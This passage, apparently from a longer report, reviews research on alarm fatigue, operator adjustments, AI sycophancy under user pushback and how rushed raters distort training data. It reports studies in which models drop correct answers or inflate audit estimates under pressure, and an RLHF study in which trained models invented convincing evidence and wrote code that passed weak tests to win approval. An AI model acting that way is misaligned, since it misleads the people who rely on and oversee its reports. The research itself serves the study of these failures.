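| Alerts | 200 | 30 |
| Patients with sepsis who trigger an alert | 19 | 12 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 9.5% | 40% |
| Chance that a patient without an alert has sepsis | 1 in 800 | About 1 in 120 |

If nurses respond to only half of the sensitive setting's alerts, they will find nine or ten patients with sepsis, even though the setting itself misses only one. They would find 12 by responding to every alert from the strict setting.

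If missing sepsis is ten times as harmful as following the protocol unnecessarily, as in the earlier example, an alert deserves a response when it is more than about 9% likely to be right. The sensitive alarm is right slightly more often than that, so the nurses who ignore it are giving it a little less weight than it deserves. If the alerts were right 5% of the time, ignoring them would be reasonable unless something else about the patient looked worrying.

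In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. This strategy usually works badly. If a quarter of the alarms are true and nobody can tell which, people who respond to a quarter of them will miss three-quarters of the emergencies. They would do better to respond to every alarm or, if emergencies are minor and responding takes a lot of effort, to none.

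False alarms can also make operators trust an alarm less when it is silent, although they give no reason to think it misses real problems. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley reported in 2007 that false alarms reduced trust in both the alerts and the silence. That could happen if people form one general opinion of a system instead of judging its alerts and its silence separately.

The cry wolf effect isn't inevitable. In a 2009 study, Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. About 45% of the alerts were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They can see the traffic for themselves, so they can judge whether each alert is true, which is much harder for someone who has only the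 alarm.

Clinicians expect to trust AI less when a mistake would do more harm. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 people, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. Three-quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, compared with 44% for critically ill ones. The difference would mean they give the AI's advice less weight than it deserves only if the AI were equally accurate for both groups, and it may well be less accurate for patients whose condition changes quickly. The cases were also hypothetical, and 35 of the 57 respondents had never used AI in clinical practice.

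### Letting people change the algorithm's answer

Algorithm aversion can lead people to discount everything a system reports. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform a human.

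In a second paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers let some participants modify the model's forecasts. These participants were considerably more likely to choose the model, and they made better forecasts as a result. Even permission to move a forecast by a few points made the model more attractive, and permission to move it further made little difference. This suggests that people wanted some say in the result more than full control.

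This gives employers a reason to tolerate some adjusting. The small changes that Fildes and Goodwin considered a waste of time may help if making them leads planners to use a forecast they would otherwise throw out. Limiting the size of the changes also limits the harm they can do. If an operator can move a calibrated probability by no more than five percentage points, the change adds at most 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. But the same limit would stop an operator with important news from making a large enough change, so operators need some way to ask for an exception.

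Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had no boss who wanted a particular answer. At work, operators who are allowed to make small changes could use them to move every forecast a little closer to the target. If twelve monthly forecasts are each 5% too high, the year's plan is also 5% too high, whereas random changes would partly cancel out.

### Reviewing a machine's grades

People may also change a report because of who they think wrote it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this in a randomised experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. They gave education experts the same student work and the same recommended grades to review, but told some that the grades came from an AI and others that they came from a human grader.

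Parker (2026) reports in *Humans Monitoring AI* that when a recommended grade was harsher than experts would have given, they raised it more if they thought an AI had produced it. The resulting gap in fairness was 22% larger with the AI label than with the human one. Parker doesn't say how many marks this amounted to, so it is hard to judge how much it would matter to a student.

The researchers suggest this happens because experts respect a colleague's professional judgment and feel freer to correct a machine. Similarly, in the experiment by Aschauer and colleagues, some managers stayed closer to a human's bad forecast than to an identical one from an AI.

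The label affected how much experts changed the grades, but we can't tell from this which group was right. The experts who thought they were reviewing an AI discounted good advice if the harsh grades were fair, but they did better than the others, who deferred too much to a colleague, if the grades were too harsh. We would need an independent set of correct grades to decide. Parker suggests hiding the source until reviewers have given their own judgment. This would remove the label's effect, but it would also hide useful information where AI and human graders tend to make different mistakes.

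### The USS Vincennes

Operators can also misreport what a system shows without meaning to. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

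The ship's Aegis combat system tracked and recorded the aircraft's flight. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, found from the recordings that the airliner had climbed continuously from take-off until the missiles hit it. But in the last minute or so, crew members reported that it was descending, which made it look like an attacker approaching the ship.

Fogarty's report attributes this to "scenario fulfillment". An operator had earlier reported a military identification signal, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The report suggests that once crew members believed they were facing a fighter, stress led them to unconsciously distort the data to fit that belief. In the terms used here, they adjusted what the system reported, though the pressure came from danger and expectation rather than from a manager.

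The display may have contributed. The large screens didn't show altitude, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive numbers on a small screen. The system had also given the airliner a new track number and reused its old one for another plane, which was descending. Some later analysts have proposed that the crew read that plane's altitude instead of the airliner's. If so, nobody distorted the reading, and a clearer display would have helped more than stress training.

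The recordings can't settle this, because they contain the system's data but not what each person saw or thought. "Scenario fulfillment" fits the facts, but investigators could apply it to almost any mistake that matched what someone expected. The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. His ship wasn't in the gunfight, which fits the idea that stress mattered, but the two crews also had different equipment and information.

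It is also uncertain how much the altitude reports affected the captain's decision, because the aircraft was flying towards the ship and hadn't answered radio warnings. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's information. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody could be certain how the reports of a descent had influenced the captain.

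### When the operator should change the report

An operator who has relevant information that the assistant lacks should usually act on it. The 2006 paper by Fildes and colleagues cites experiments in which adjusting a statistical forecast for a coming event, such as a sales promotion, tended to improve accuracy if the forecast had left the event out and the information about it was reliable. People often made forecasts less accurate when they had no such information and were responding to patterns in random noise. In one experiment they kept making these changes even though a display showed that the changes were costing them money.

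How much an operator changes the AI's estimate should depend on how strong the new evidence is. Suppose an assistant gives a 30% chance that a machine will fail this month, and a technician hears a noise that is three times as common in machines about to fail as in others. The odds of failure rise from 3:7 to 9:7, so the technician should report about 56%.

This calculation is correct only if the assistant hadn't already accounted for the noise. If its 30% included data from a microphone on the machine, the technician has counted the same evidence twice. The report should then have stayed at 30%, and changing it adds about 0.07 to the expected Brier score, which is more than the other operator added by writing 10% to avoid an argument. Operators therefore need to know what information the assistant used, which they often can't tell from a score or a fluent paragraph.

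An organisation that saves the assistant's original figures to score calibration can also use them to check whether operators changed them because of evidence or pressure, provided operators give a specific reason for each change. Changes based on good evidence should bring reports closer to the outcomes. Changes made under pressure tend to move reports towards a target, and to be larger when the assistant's forecast is further from it. Perhaps few organisations have the records needed for this check. In a survey described by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

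## How the assistant's answers and confidence move when a user pushes back

Instead of editing a report, an operator can press the assistant to change it, and the result then looks like the assistant's own work.

### How pressure reaches the assistant

A chatbot generates each reply from the text of the conversation so far. A remark like "the client is hoping for a low figure" is part of that text, just like the client's accounts, so it can affect the answer. Operators can also challenge an answer, claim rank or expertise, or demand a one-word verdict that leaves no room to express doubt.

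Even a neutral question can affect a model's confidence if it names an answer. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model that reports 60% confidence that an obscure person was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that the same person was born in 1990. When they tested Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, its confidence in competing answers often added up to more than 100%, especially on questions it got wrong. They correct for this by dividing each figure by the total, which would turn each 60% into 50%.

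Pushback from a user can change the assistant's answer, its stated confidence or its internal confidence. Researchers estimate internal confidence from the probabilities a model gives to possible words, or from activity inside the model. Suppose an assistant first answers "A, 80% sure" and, after an objection, "B, 80% sure". Its answer has changed while its stated confidence has stayed at 80%, and a measure of internal confidence might still favour A.

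### How much movement is right

An assistant should change its mind when it learns something, and Bayes' rule gives the right amount. Suppose it is 80% sure of A on a question with two possible answers. A user who is right 60% of the time on such questions says the answer is B. If A is right, the user had a 40% chance of saying B, and if B is right, a 60% chance. The assistant's confidence in A should therefore be:

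(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

If the assistant's confidence in A falls from 80% to 73% when the user disagrees, that is proper updating, and the assistant should still answer A. A fall to 40% would be right only if the user was correct about 86% of the time. This calculation assumes that the user's mistakes are independent of the assistant's.

Repeating the objection adds no evidence. If the assistant wrongly treated each repetition as a new opinion, its confidence in A would fall to 64%, then 54%, then 44%, and it would switch to B the fourth time the user objected. A manager who would call any estimate too high provides no evidence even the first time. But if a user produces a signed contract that the assistant hasn't seen, the contract may justify a complete reversal.

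### Telling deference from updating

Researchers don't know how accurate real users are, so they need another standard for how much a model's confidence should change. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) derives one from the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 50% chance of success and treats a new piece of information as twice as likely if the negotiation will succeed as if it will fail. By Bayes' rule, its estimate should rise to 67%. Researchers can tell that an estimate of 80% is inconsistent with those probabilities without knowing how the negotiation ended, so the method also works for moral questions, which have no agreed answer.

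Atwell and colleagues then add an opinion to the prompt, attributing it either to a third party or to the user. Either could be evidence, so they count only the extra movement towards the user's opinion as specific to the user. They tested models on forecasting how conversations would end, moral judgments and judgments of what different cultures find acceptable. Their average results imply roughly these answers where a model would otherwise say 50%:

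| Model | A third party believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 48% | 63% |

Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift would have happened regardless of who held the opinion, while Llama shifted only when the opinion was the user's. The comparison assumes that the user and the third party deserve equal weight, which is reasonable in this experiment, but at work the user often knows more about the case than a third party.

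The method's Bayesian target also leaves out the user's opinion, so it would count the justified fall from 80% to 73% as an error. And a user's opinion can make a model look more rational by accident. It reduced GPT-4o-mini's error where the model had underreacted to the evidence, and increased it by about as much where the model had overreacted.

More recent models also respond to how credible a source seems. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models hard multiple-choice questions with a claim supporting a different answer from the model's own. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

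In one version, the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's wrong claims had about as much effect as before, so winning the reader's approval was apparently not the only reason the models agreed with the user. Approval could still be the original cause, if training on human ratings gave the models a habit of agreeing that persists when the user won't see the answer.

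Two of the models show why a low rate of agreement with users isn't enough. Half of the claims in this comparison were right and half were wrong:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the user's answer | 21% | 78% |
| Adopted a credible source's answer | 27% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also ignored most claims from credible sources. It had a high threshold for changing its answer and hardly distinguished the two sources (d′ of about 0.2). Sonnet 5 had a low threshold but distinguished them better (d′ of about 1.3). Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less willing to accept a credible source's answer. An operator who tells an assistant "don't just agree with me" may therefore also make it harder to correct.

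### Disagreeing and supplying an answer

Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that sycophancy was common across commercial assistants, and traced it partly to human ratings that reward agreement. In the FlipFlop experiment, first published the same year, Laban and colleagues found that just asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. But users who object often suggest another answer too, and either the objection or the suggestion could lead the model to change its answer.

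Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the two by giving small open models the same trivia questions and varying only the user's next message. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of 200 questions correctly.

| User's next message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says it is wrong, offers no alternative | 12 | 71 |
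| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says it is wrong and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says it is wrong and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(Most of the 15 right answers lost when the user objected and gave the right answer were scoring errors, such as a failure to recognise another form of the same name.)

When a user disagreed without supplying another answer, the model abandoned 71 right answers and its accuracy fell from about 60% to 30%. Tran's conclusion that the supplied answer moves the model and disagreement hardly matters is therefore fair only for the wrong answers that were corrected. An operator who says "I think that's wrong" to test an answer will lose many good answers and correct few bad ones.

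A wrong answer stated plainly did more than twice as much damage as the same answer with an objection. An operator might therefore mislead an assistant more easily with a passing remark than with an argument. Phi-4, a larger model, was more selective. When the user objected and gave an answer, it switched to the right answer 50 times and from a right answer to a wrong one only 8 times.

Tran invited Qwen2.5-7B to abstain if it wasn't confident. It abstained on 94% of the 81 questions it still had wrong after being asked again, but also on 62% of the questions it had right. Starting a new chat corrected none of the 81 errors.

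### Four measures of confidence

Tran also measured the model's confidence in four ways in the same conversations. The first two were the confidence figure the model stated and the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. The third was a probe, a simple classifier that Tran had trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether first answers were right. The fourth was a self-check, the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true.

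| Average change in Qwen2.5-7B | Asked again | Told it was wrong and given a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Probability of the answer's words | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Probe | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Self-check | +0.01 | −0.26 |

When the user only asked again, the model's stated confidence fell while two of the internal measures of confidence rose. A researcher could therefore report that the model had become less or more confident, depending on the measure.

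When the model switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, its self-check score fell by an average of 0.85, to 0.15 or lower in every case. The model thus rated its new answer as probably false. This suggests that a separate true-or-false question could catch some of these reversals, although the result comes from one small model.

Calibration scores can improve even as a model's answers get worse. After the user gave wrong answers, the expected calibration error of the model's stated confidence improved from 0.50 to 0.38, but the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. Its average stated confidence was still more than 30 percentage points too low.

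### Confidence without pushback

An assistant's confidence may also drift when nobody objects. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, put questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and followed each question with four neutral requests, such as to elaborate or explain the reasoning. Claude's stated confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points over the five turns, almost entirely because of a 9.4-point fall on open-ended questions. The other two models' confidence hardly changed.

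Harshavardhan also reports that GPT-5.2's calibration error rose from 0.36 to 0.63. But it was 0.06 on the turn before, and each model answered only 15 questions in this condition, so the rise is probably noise. The scoring also seems unreliable. When the researcher asked Gemini the same questions in separate chats, its calibration error fell from 0.33 to almost zero after the first chat. Gemini had no access to the earlier chats and couldn't have learned from them, so the scoring must have been unstable. The study gives some reason to suspect that Claude grows more hesitant as it elaborates, but no good evidence that long conversations damage calibration.

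There is much better evidence that models are too confident in their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models questions, each with a possible answer. They placed the answer either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how they asked. When they asked for a percentage, the gap ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 for the larger Qwen3 model.

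This is consistent with the research on sycophancy, because the user here asked for an assessment of an answer and didn't object to anything. A model can be overconfident when asked to rate its own work and still abandon that work when someone disagrees. An operator who wants a more realistic confidence estimate can paste the assistant's answer into a new message and ask how likely it is to be right, without saying who wrote it or whether they agree with it.

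### Rank, repetition and difficulty

Some models give in more often when a user claims authority. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials in which a user made a false medical claim to one of five open models. When the user challenged a correct answer, models gave in 5.1% of the time to a layperson and 9.0% of the time to someone claiming to be a physician. After accounting for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 2.6 times as high for the claimed physician.

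A physician's opinion on medicine deserves more weight, so models can reasonably shift somewhat more in response to it. But they still gave in to 6.3% of challenges when their instructions contained the verified answer, compared with 7.8% when they didn't. Surprisingly, citing fabricated guidelines in a challenge reduced the rate from 8.7% to 5.7%, apparently because models examined the claim more closely.

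In other experiments, an appeal to authority was little more persuasive than a bare assertion, or even less persuasive. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), models that work with both images and text gave in to a plain statement of the wrong answer 58% of the time and to an appeal to authority 45% of the time.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with extended reasoning switched off. A scripted user pushed an answer three times, sometimes adding an appeal to authority, another fallacy or an emotional plea. By the end, models had adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition and 12.9% of those with fallacies. When models gave way, they did so after the first push 84% of the time, so persistence wasn't the main problem.

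The difficulty of checking the claim mattered far more. The models almost never gave way on common facts (1.3%). On logic puzzles, they gave way 6% of the time when a single clue disproved the user's answer, and 48% of the time when disproving it took 12 or 16 clues. On personal decisions, which have no answer to check, they endorsed the user's preference 77% of the time.

On the hard puzzles, models adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. Yang and colleagues call it deference when a model adopts the user's answer to a puzzle it can't reliably solve. A model that has no idea of the answer may be right to prefer the user's, but it should say that it couldn't check it. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never adopted the user's wrong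 answer.

We can learn little about urgency from these experiments. The harshest prompt in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) combined a claim that a doctor had verified a wrong entry with an order to "withdraw your disagreement and confirm it now". GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 occasionally gave way in these tests, but we can't separate the effect of the doctor's authority from that of the urgency because the prompt used both.

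### Asking the assistant to change a finding

Developers have written rules that apply when a user pushes back. Anthropic's constitution, its 2026 statement of how Claude should behave, asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasize and phrase bad news kindly, but it should not mislead people, and it should be open about how confident it is. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant not to change its stance solely to agree with the user, and not to let the phrasing of a question change the facts in its answer.

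Under either set of rules, an assistant that has reported a 35% chance of a late delivery can make the warning shorter or gentler when asked, but it shouldn't replace the 35% with "a small risk" to please the operator's manager.

Models don't always meet this standard. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), GPT-5.2, acting as a tutor, gave way to pressure from authority or social feeling in roughly 16% to 19% of cases. The rate hardly depended on how confident the student sounded.

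*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested nine models on a task much closer to office work, estimating account balances on behalf of an auditor. In one case, a company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the auditors expected $1.95 million. Management gave two explanations, each accounting for $550,000 of the gap, but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported $1.4 million. After a model reached the supported figure, someone said the figure was too high or too low, without giving a reason.

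The six commercial models, from OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude 5.5 families, lowered an estimate in only 10 of 538 trials when a partner in the audit firm or a colleague asked, and never when the client's finance chief asked. They raised it more often, in 25% of trials when the partner called it too low and 19% when a colleague did, compared with 4% when someone just asked them to confirm it. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimate for the partner in 2% of trials, and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 50%. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, moved their estimates the way the partner wanted, up or down, in at least 89% of trials.

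An estimate of $1.95 million doesn't reflect documents that the model had already accepted, which is a problem even if caution seems harmless in an auditor. Respect for the partner's knowledge doesn't explain the pattern well, because the commercial models would then have lowered their estimates for the partner too. They also gave almost no weight to a finance chief's request for a higher figure. That request could be informative, since a higher figure reduces the company's reported profit, although companies sometimes overstate such reserves to save profit for a later year.

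Wang then hinted at a career reward for the human auditor by having the partner mention promotions or the finance chief mention a job opening at the client. Across all nine models, the hint cut the share of trials in which the model gave way from 13% to 3.5%. When the hint came from the finance chief, models referred the matter to someone more senior in 82% of trials, versus 5% when the finance chief added an irrelevant remark instead.

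The models differed more when the hint came from the partner. GPT-6 Sol escalated the matter in 83% of those trials but still gave way in 5%. Claude Opus 5.5 never gave way, so the estimate stood, but it also never escalated, so nobody senior would have learned from it that a partner had hinted at a promotion while disputing an audit figure.

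## How pressured judgments distort training data and calibration checks

When a user talks an assistant into a different answer, the effect usually ends with the conversation. Operators can also affect an assistant over months, through its training data and its tests. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings, and organisations often score an assistant against answers that reviewers previously accepted or corrected. If the raters or reviewers were in a hurry, their mistakes become part of the training data or the test.

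### Reviewed answers as the truth

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 statements at 90% confidence and 800 of them are right, so it is overconfident by ten percentage points. Reviewers correct half of the 200 errors and overturn nothing that was right. The organisation then scores the assistant against the reviewed file, which counts the 100 missed errors as right answers. The assistant appears to be right 900 times out of 1,000, so an auditor concludes that it is perfectly calibrated.

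As long as reviewers overturn nothing that was right, the general rule is:

recorded accuracy = 1 − (error rate × share of errors caught)

| Errors caught | Recorded accuracy | How the assistant appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Underconfident by 10 points |
| 25% | 95% | Underconfident by 5 points |
| 50% | 90% | Perfectly calibrated |
| 75% | 85% | Overconfident by 5 points |
| 100% | 80% | Overconfident by 10 points (the truth) |

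Careless reviewing makes the assistant look more accurate. If a deadline lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch from 75% to 25%, recorded accuracy rises from 85% to 95%, and a manager might conclude that the assistant has improved and needs less review. The distortion could be larger where people approve requests out of habit. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and reviewers who caught errors at that rate would make this assistant look 97% accurate. A developer who trusted the 95% figure might also raise the assistant's stated confidence to 95%, which would leave it overconfident by 15 points instead of 10.

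Reviewers cause the opposite distortion when they reject right answers, which they might do if their manager expects to see corrections. Suppose another assistant is right on 900 of 1,000 statements at 90% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. If reviewers catch all 100 errors but also overturn 90 right answers, recorded accuracy is 81% and the assistant looks overconfident by nine points.

The two kinds of mistake can also cancel out, so that the override rate matches the assistant's error rate even when many of the overrides are wrong. The file then shows the assistant's true accuracy, but the wrong labels make the file poor training data.

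Hurried reviewers may also focus on the statements that the assistant expresses least confidence in. Suppose the first assistant makes another 1,000 statements at 60% confidence, and 600 are right. If reviewers catch 75% of the errors among these doubtful statements but only 25% among the confident ones, recorded accuracy is 70% for the doubtful group and 95% for the confident group. The assistant appears underconfident in both groups, although it is well calibrated on the doubtful statements and overconfident on the confident ones.

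### When a correction takes extra work

The form reviewers fill in can discourage corrections even when there is no deadline. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had prepared the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Some workers only had to mark wrong values, while others also had to enter the correct ones.

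Workers who had to enter the correct value made fewer corrections and missed more errors. But they rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised the threshold for rejecting a value without making people worse at telling correct values from wrong ones.

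Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors, but their experiment doesn't show that the extra work made the labels worse overall. It does show that a form can make an AI look more accurate, since more missed errors and fewer wrong rejections both raise its recorded accuracy. The researchers suggest having one group judge whether each value is correct and another supply the corrections, so that nobody saves effort by approving.

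A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small and few could expect to win it. Whether the first three values were all right or all wrong also made no difference. Workers with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. However, fewer than half had answered the survey about their attitudes, and people who like AI may differ in other ways.

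Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented values but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. If an AI made 100 errors of each kind, the reviewed file would show 82 of the first and 31 of the second. Anyone using the file to decide what to fix would see the second kind as about a quarter of the errors, when it was half.

### How suggestions change the answer key

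Every worker in that experiment saw a suggested value, so the results can't show what people would have written on their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) included a comparison with unaided work in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They recruited 410 people to label quotes from community conversations with themes, such as the reasons New Yorkers gave for getting a COVID vaccine. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

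People who labelled the New York quotes without seeing GPT-4's suggestions chose only 40% of the themes it had suggested. Other people, who saw the suggestions, chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how they appeared on the screen. The researchers scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing themes and wrongly added ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against the labels from people who had.

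The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the community. People working alone found four quotes in which someone said they had based their vaccine decision on data, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19.

People who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent longer on each quote than people working alone (66 to 79 seconds, compared with 54), so time pressure doesn't explain these results, although part of that time went on an extra question about the suggestions. They also felt more confident. Agreement among five people doesn't protect against distorted judgments, because seeing the same suggestion tends to make them agree.

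GPT-4's higher score against the assisted labels doesn't show that those labels were better, because people had partly copied them from GPT-4. Some of them may have been better, since choosing themes is a matter of interpretation and people working alone often disagreed.

### How ratings train the assistant

Labels like these are used for tasks such as scoring a model. Ratings influence a model more directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer. They then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

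Most raters are paid workers, but users also rate replies. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two replies, and presumes that the choice helps train a later reward model. An operator who picks the more convenient reply at the end of a long day may therefore be acting as a rater.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters short of time may judge replies by superficial features. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two such features, length and fluency, among common sources of error in preference data, since raters can prefer longer replies and fluent but wrong ones.

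Collecting more ratings helps only if the raters make different mistakes. Suppose each rater with enough time picks the more accurate of two replies 70% of the time. The majority of five independent raters will then be right 84% of the time. If a short deadline leads raters to favour polish, so that each picks the more accurate reply only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time, and adding more raters would lower that figure further.

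In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful working conditions could push many raters in the same direction like this. Most of the public evidence about strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from people who compare replies. They also point out that preference datasets usually lack records of workload, breaks or time on task, which makes the hypothesis hard to check.

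Training can also enlarge a small bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically that training makes an assistant agree more with users' false beliefs when agreeing replies are overrepresented among those the reward model scores highly.

A simplified version of their model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an assistant agrees with a false belief 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), and raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time (odds of 3 to 2). If all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies get another, light training multiplies the assistant's odds of agreeing by 1.5, which raises its agreement rate to 27%. Training five times as strong multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times, which raises the rate to 65%. If raters had preferred the correction, the same training would have made the assistant agree less.

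### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

An experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, suggested that RLHF could also make an assistant's errors harder to catch. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then hired people to judge output from before and after the training. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program.

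| Task and source of the reward | Change in how often people approved the output | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. On the stories, the trained models were better at arguing for wrong answers, for example by inventing convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

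Wen and colleagues imposed time limits only when people judged the output. The ratings of similar answers that they used for training came from people with no time limit, although people often cite the study as evidence about rushed raters. The experiment also had no group of evaluators with unlimited time, so it can't show how much of the problem the deadline caused.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found more serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The program cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

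Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign that the model was gaining reward by sacrificing accuracy. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluation.

Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, arguing that developers with limited computing power often cut long texts and that raters with little time can't check long articles either. That is a fair defence of the reward model, which stood in for a rater who hadn't read the story, but a weaker one of asking a model about a story that was mostly missing from its input.

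The story results therefore support a narrower claim, that training for approval can produce persuasive errors when neither the assistant nor the rater can consult the evidence. The programming result may be stronger. The program also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result. They also accept the general risk and say that training on user feedback has already led commercial systems to mislead people.

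### Giving people more time to check

If three minutes is too short to check an answer, people could be given more time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes of online research per question to check GPT-4's answers. The 48 two-choice questions covered surgery, two areas of law and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

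Participants stated their confidence before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and again after their research. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the 39 people in the second round, who could earn $15 for each right answer. However, participants moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones.

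Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A participant who finds that one claim in an argument is true may become more confident in its conclusion, even if the error lies elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, but online sources may also have misled non-experts on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. The study's group without AI had only ten people. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have a large group study the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, then compare the groups with and without AI on the questions it got wrong.

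In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned a chatbot about similar topics. Those who first read arguments for both possible answers did better when the chatbot's answer was wrong, but not overall. Asking raters to consider the case against an answer may therefore help more than giving them more time.

### Calibration after training for agreement

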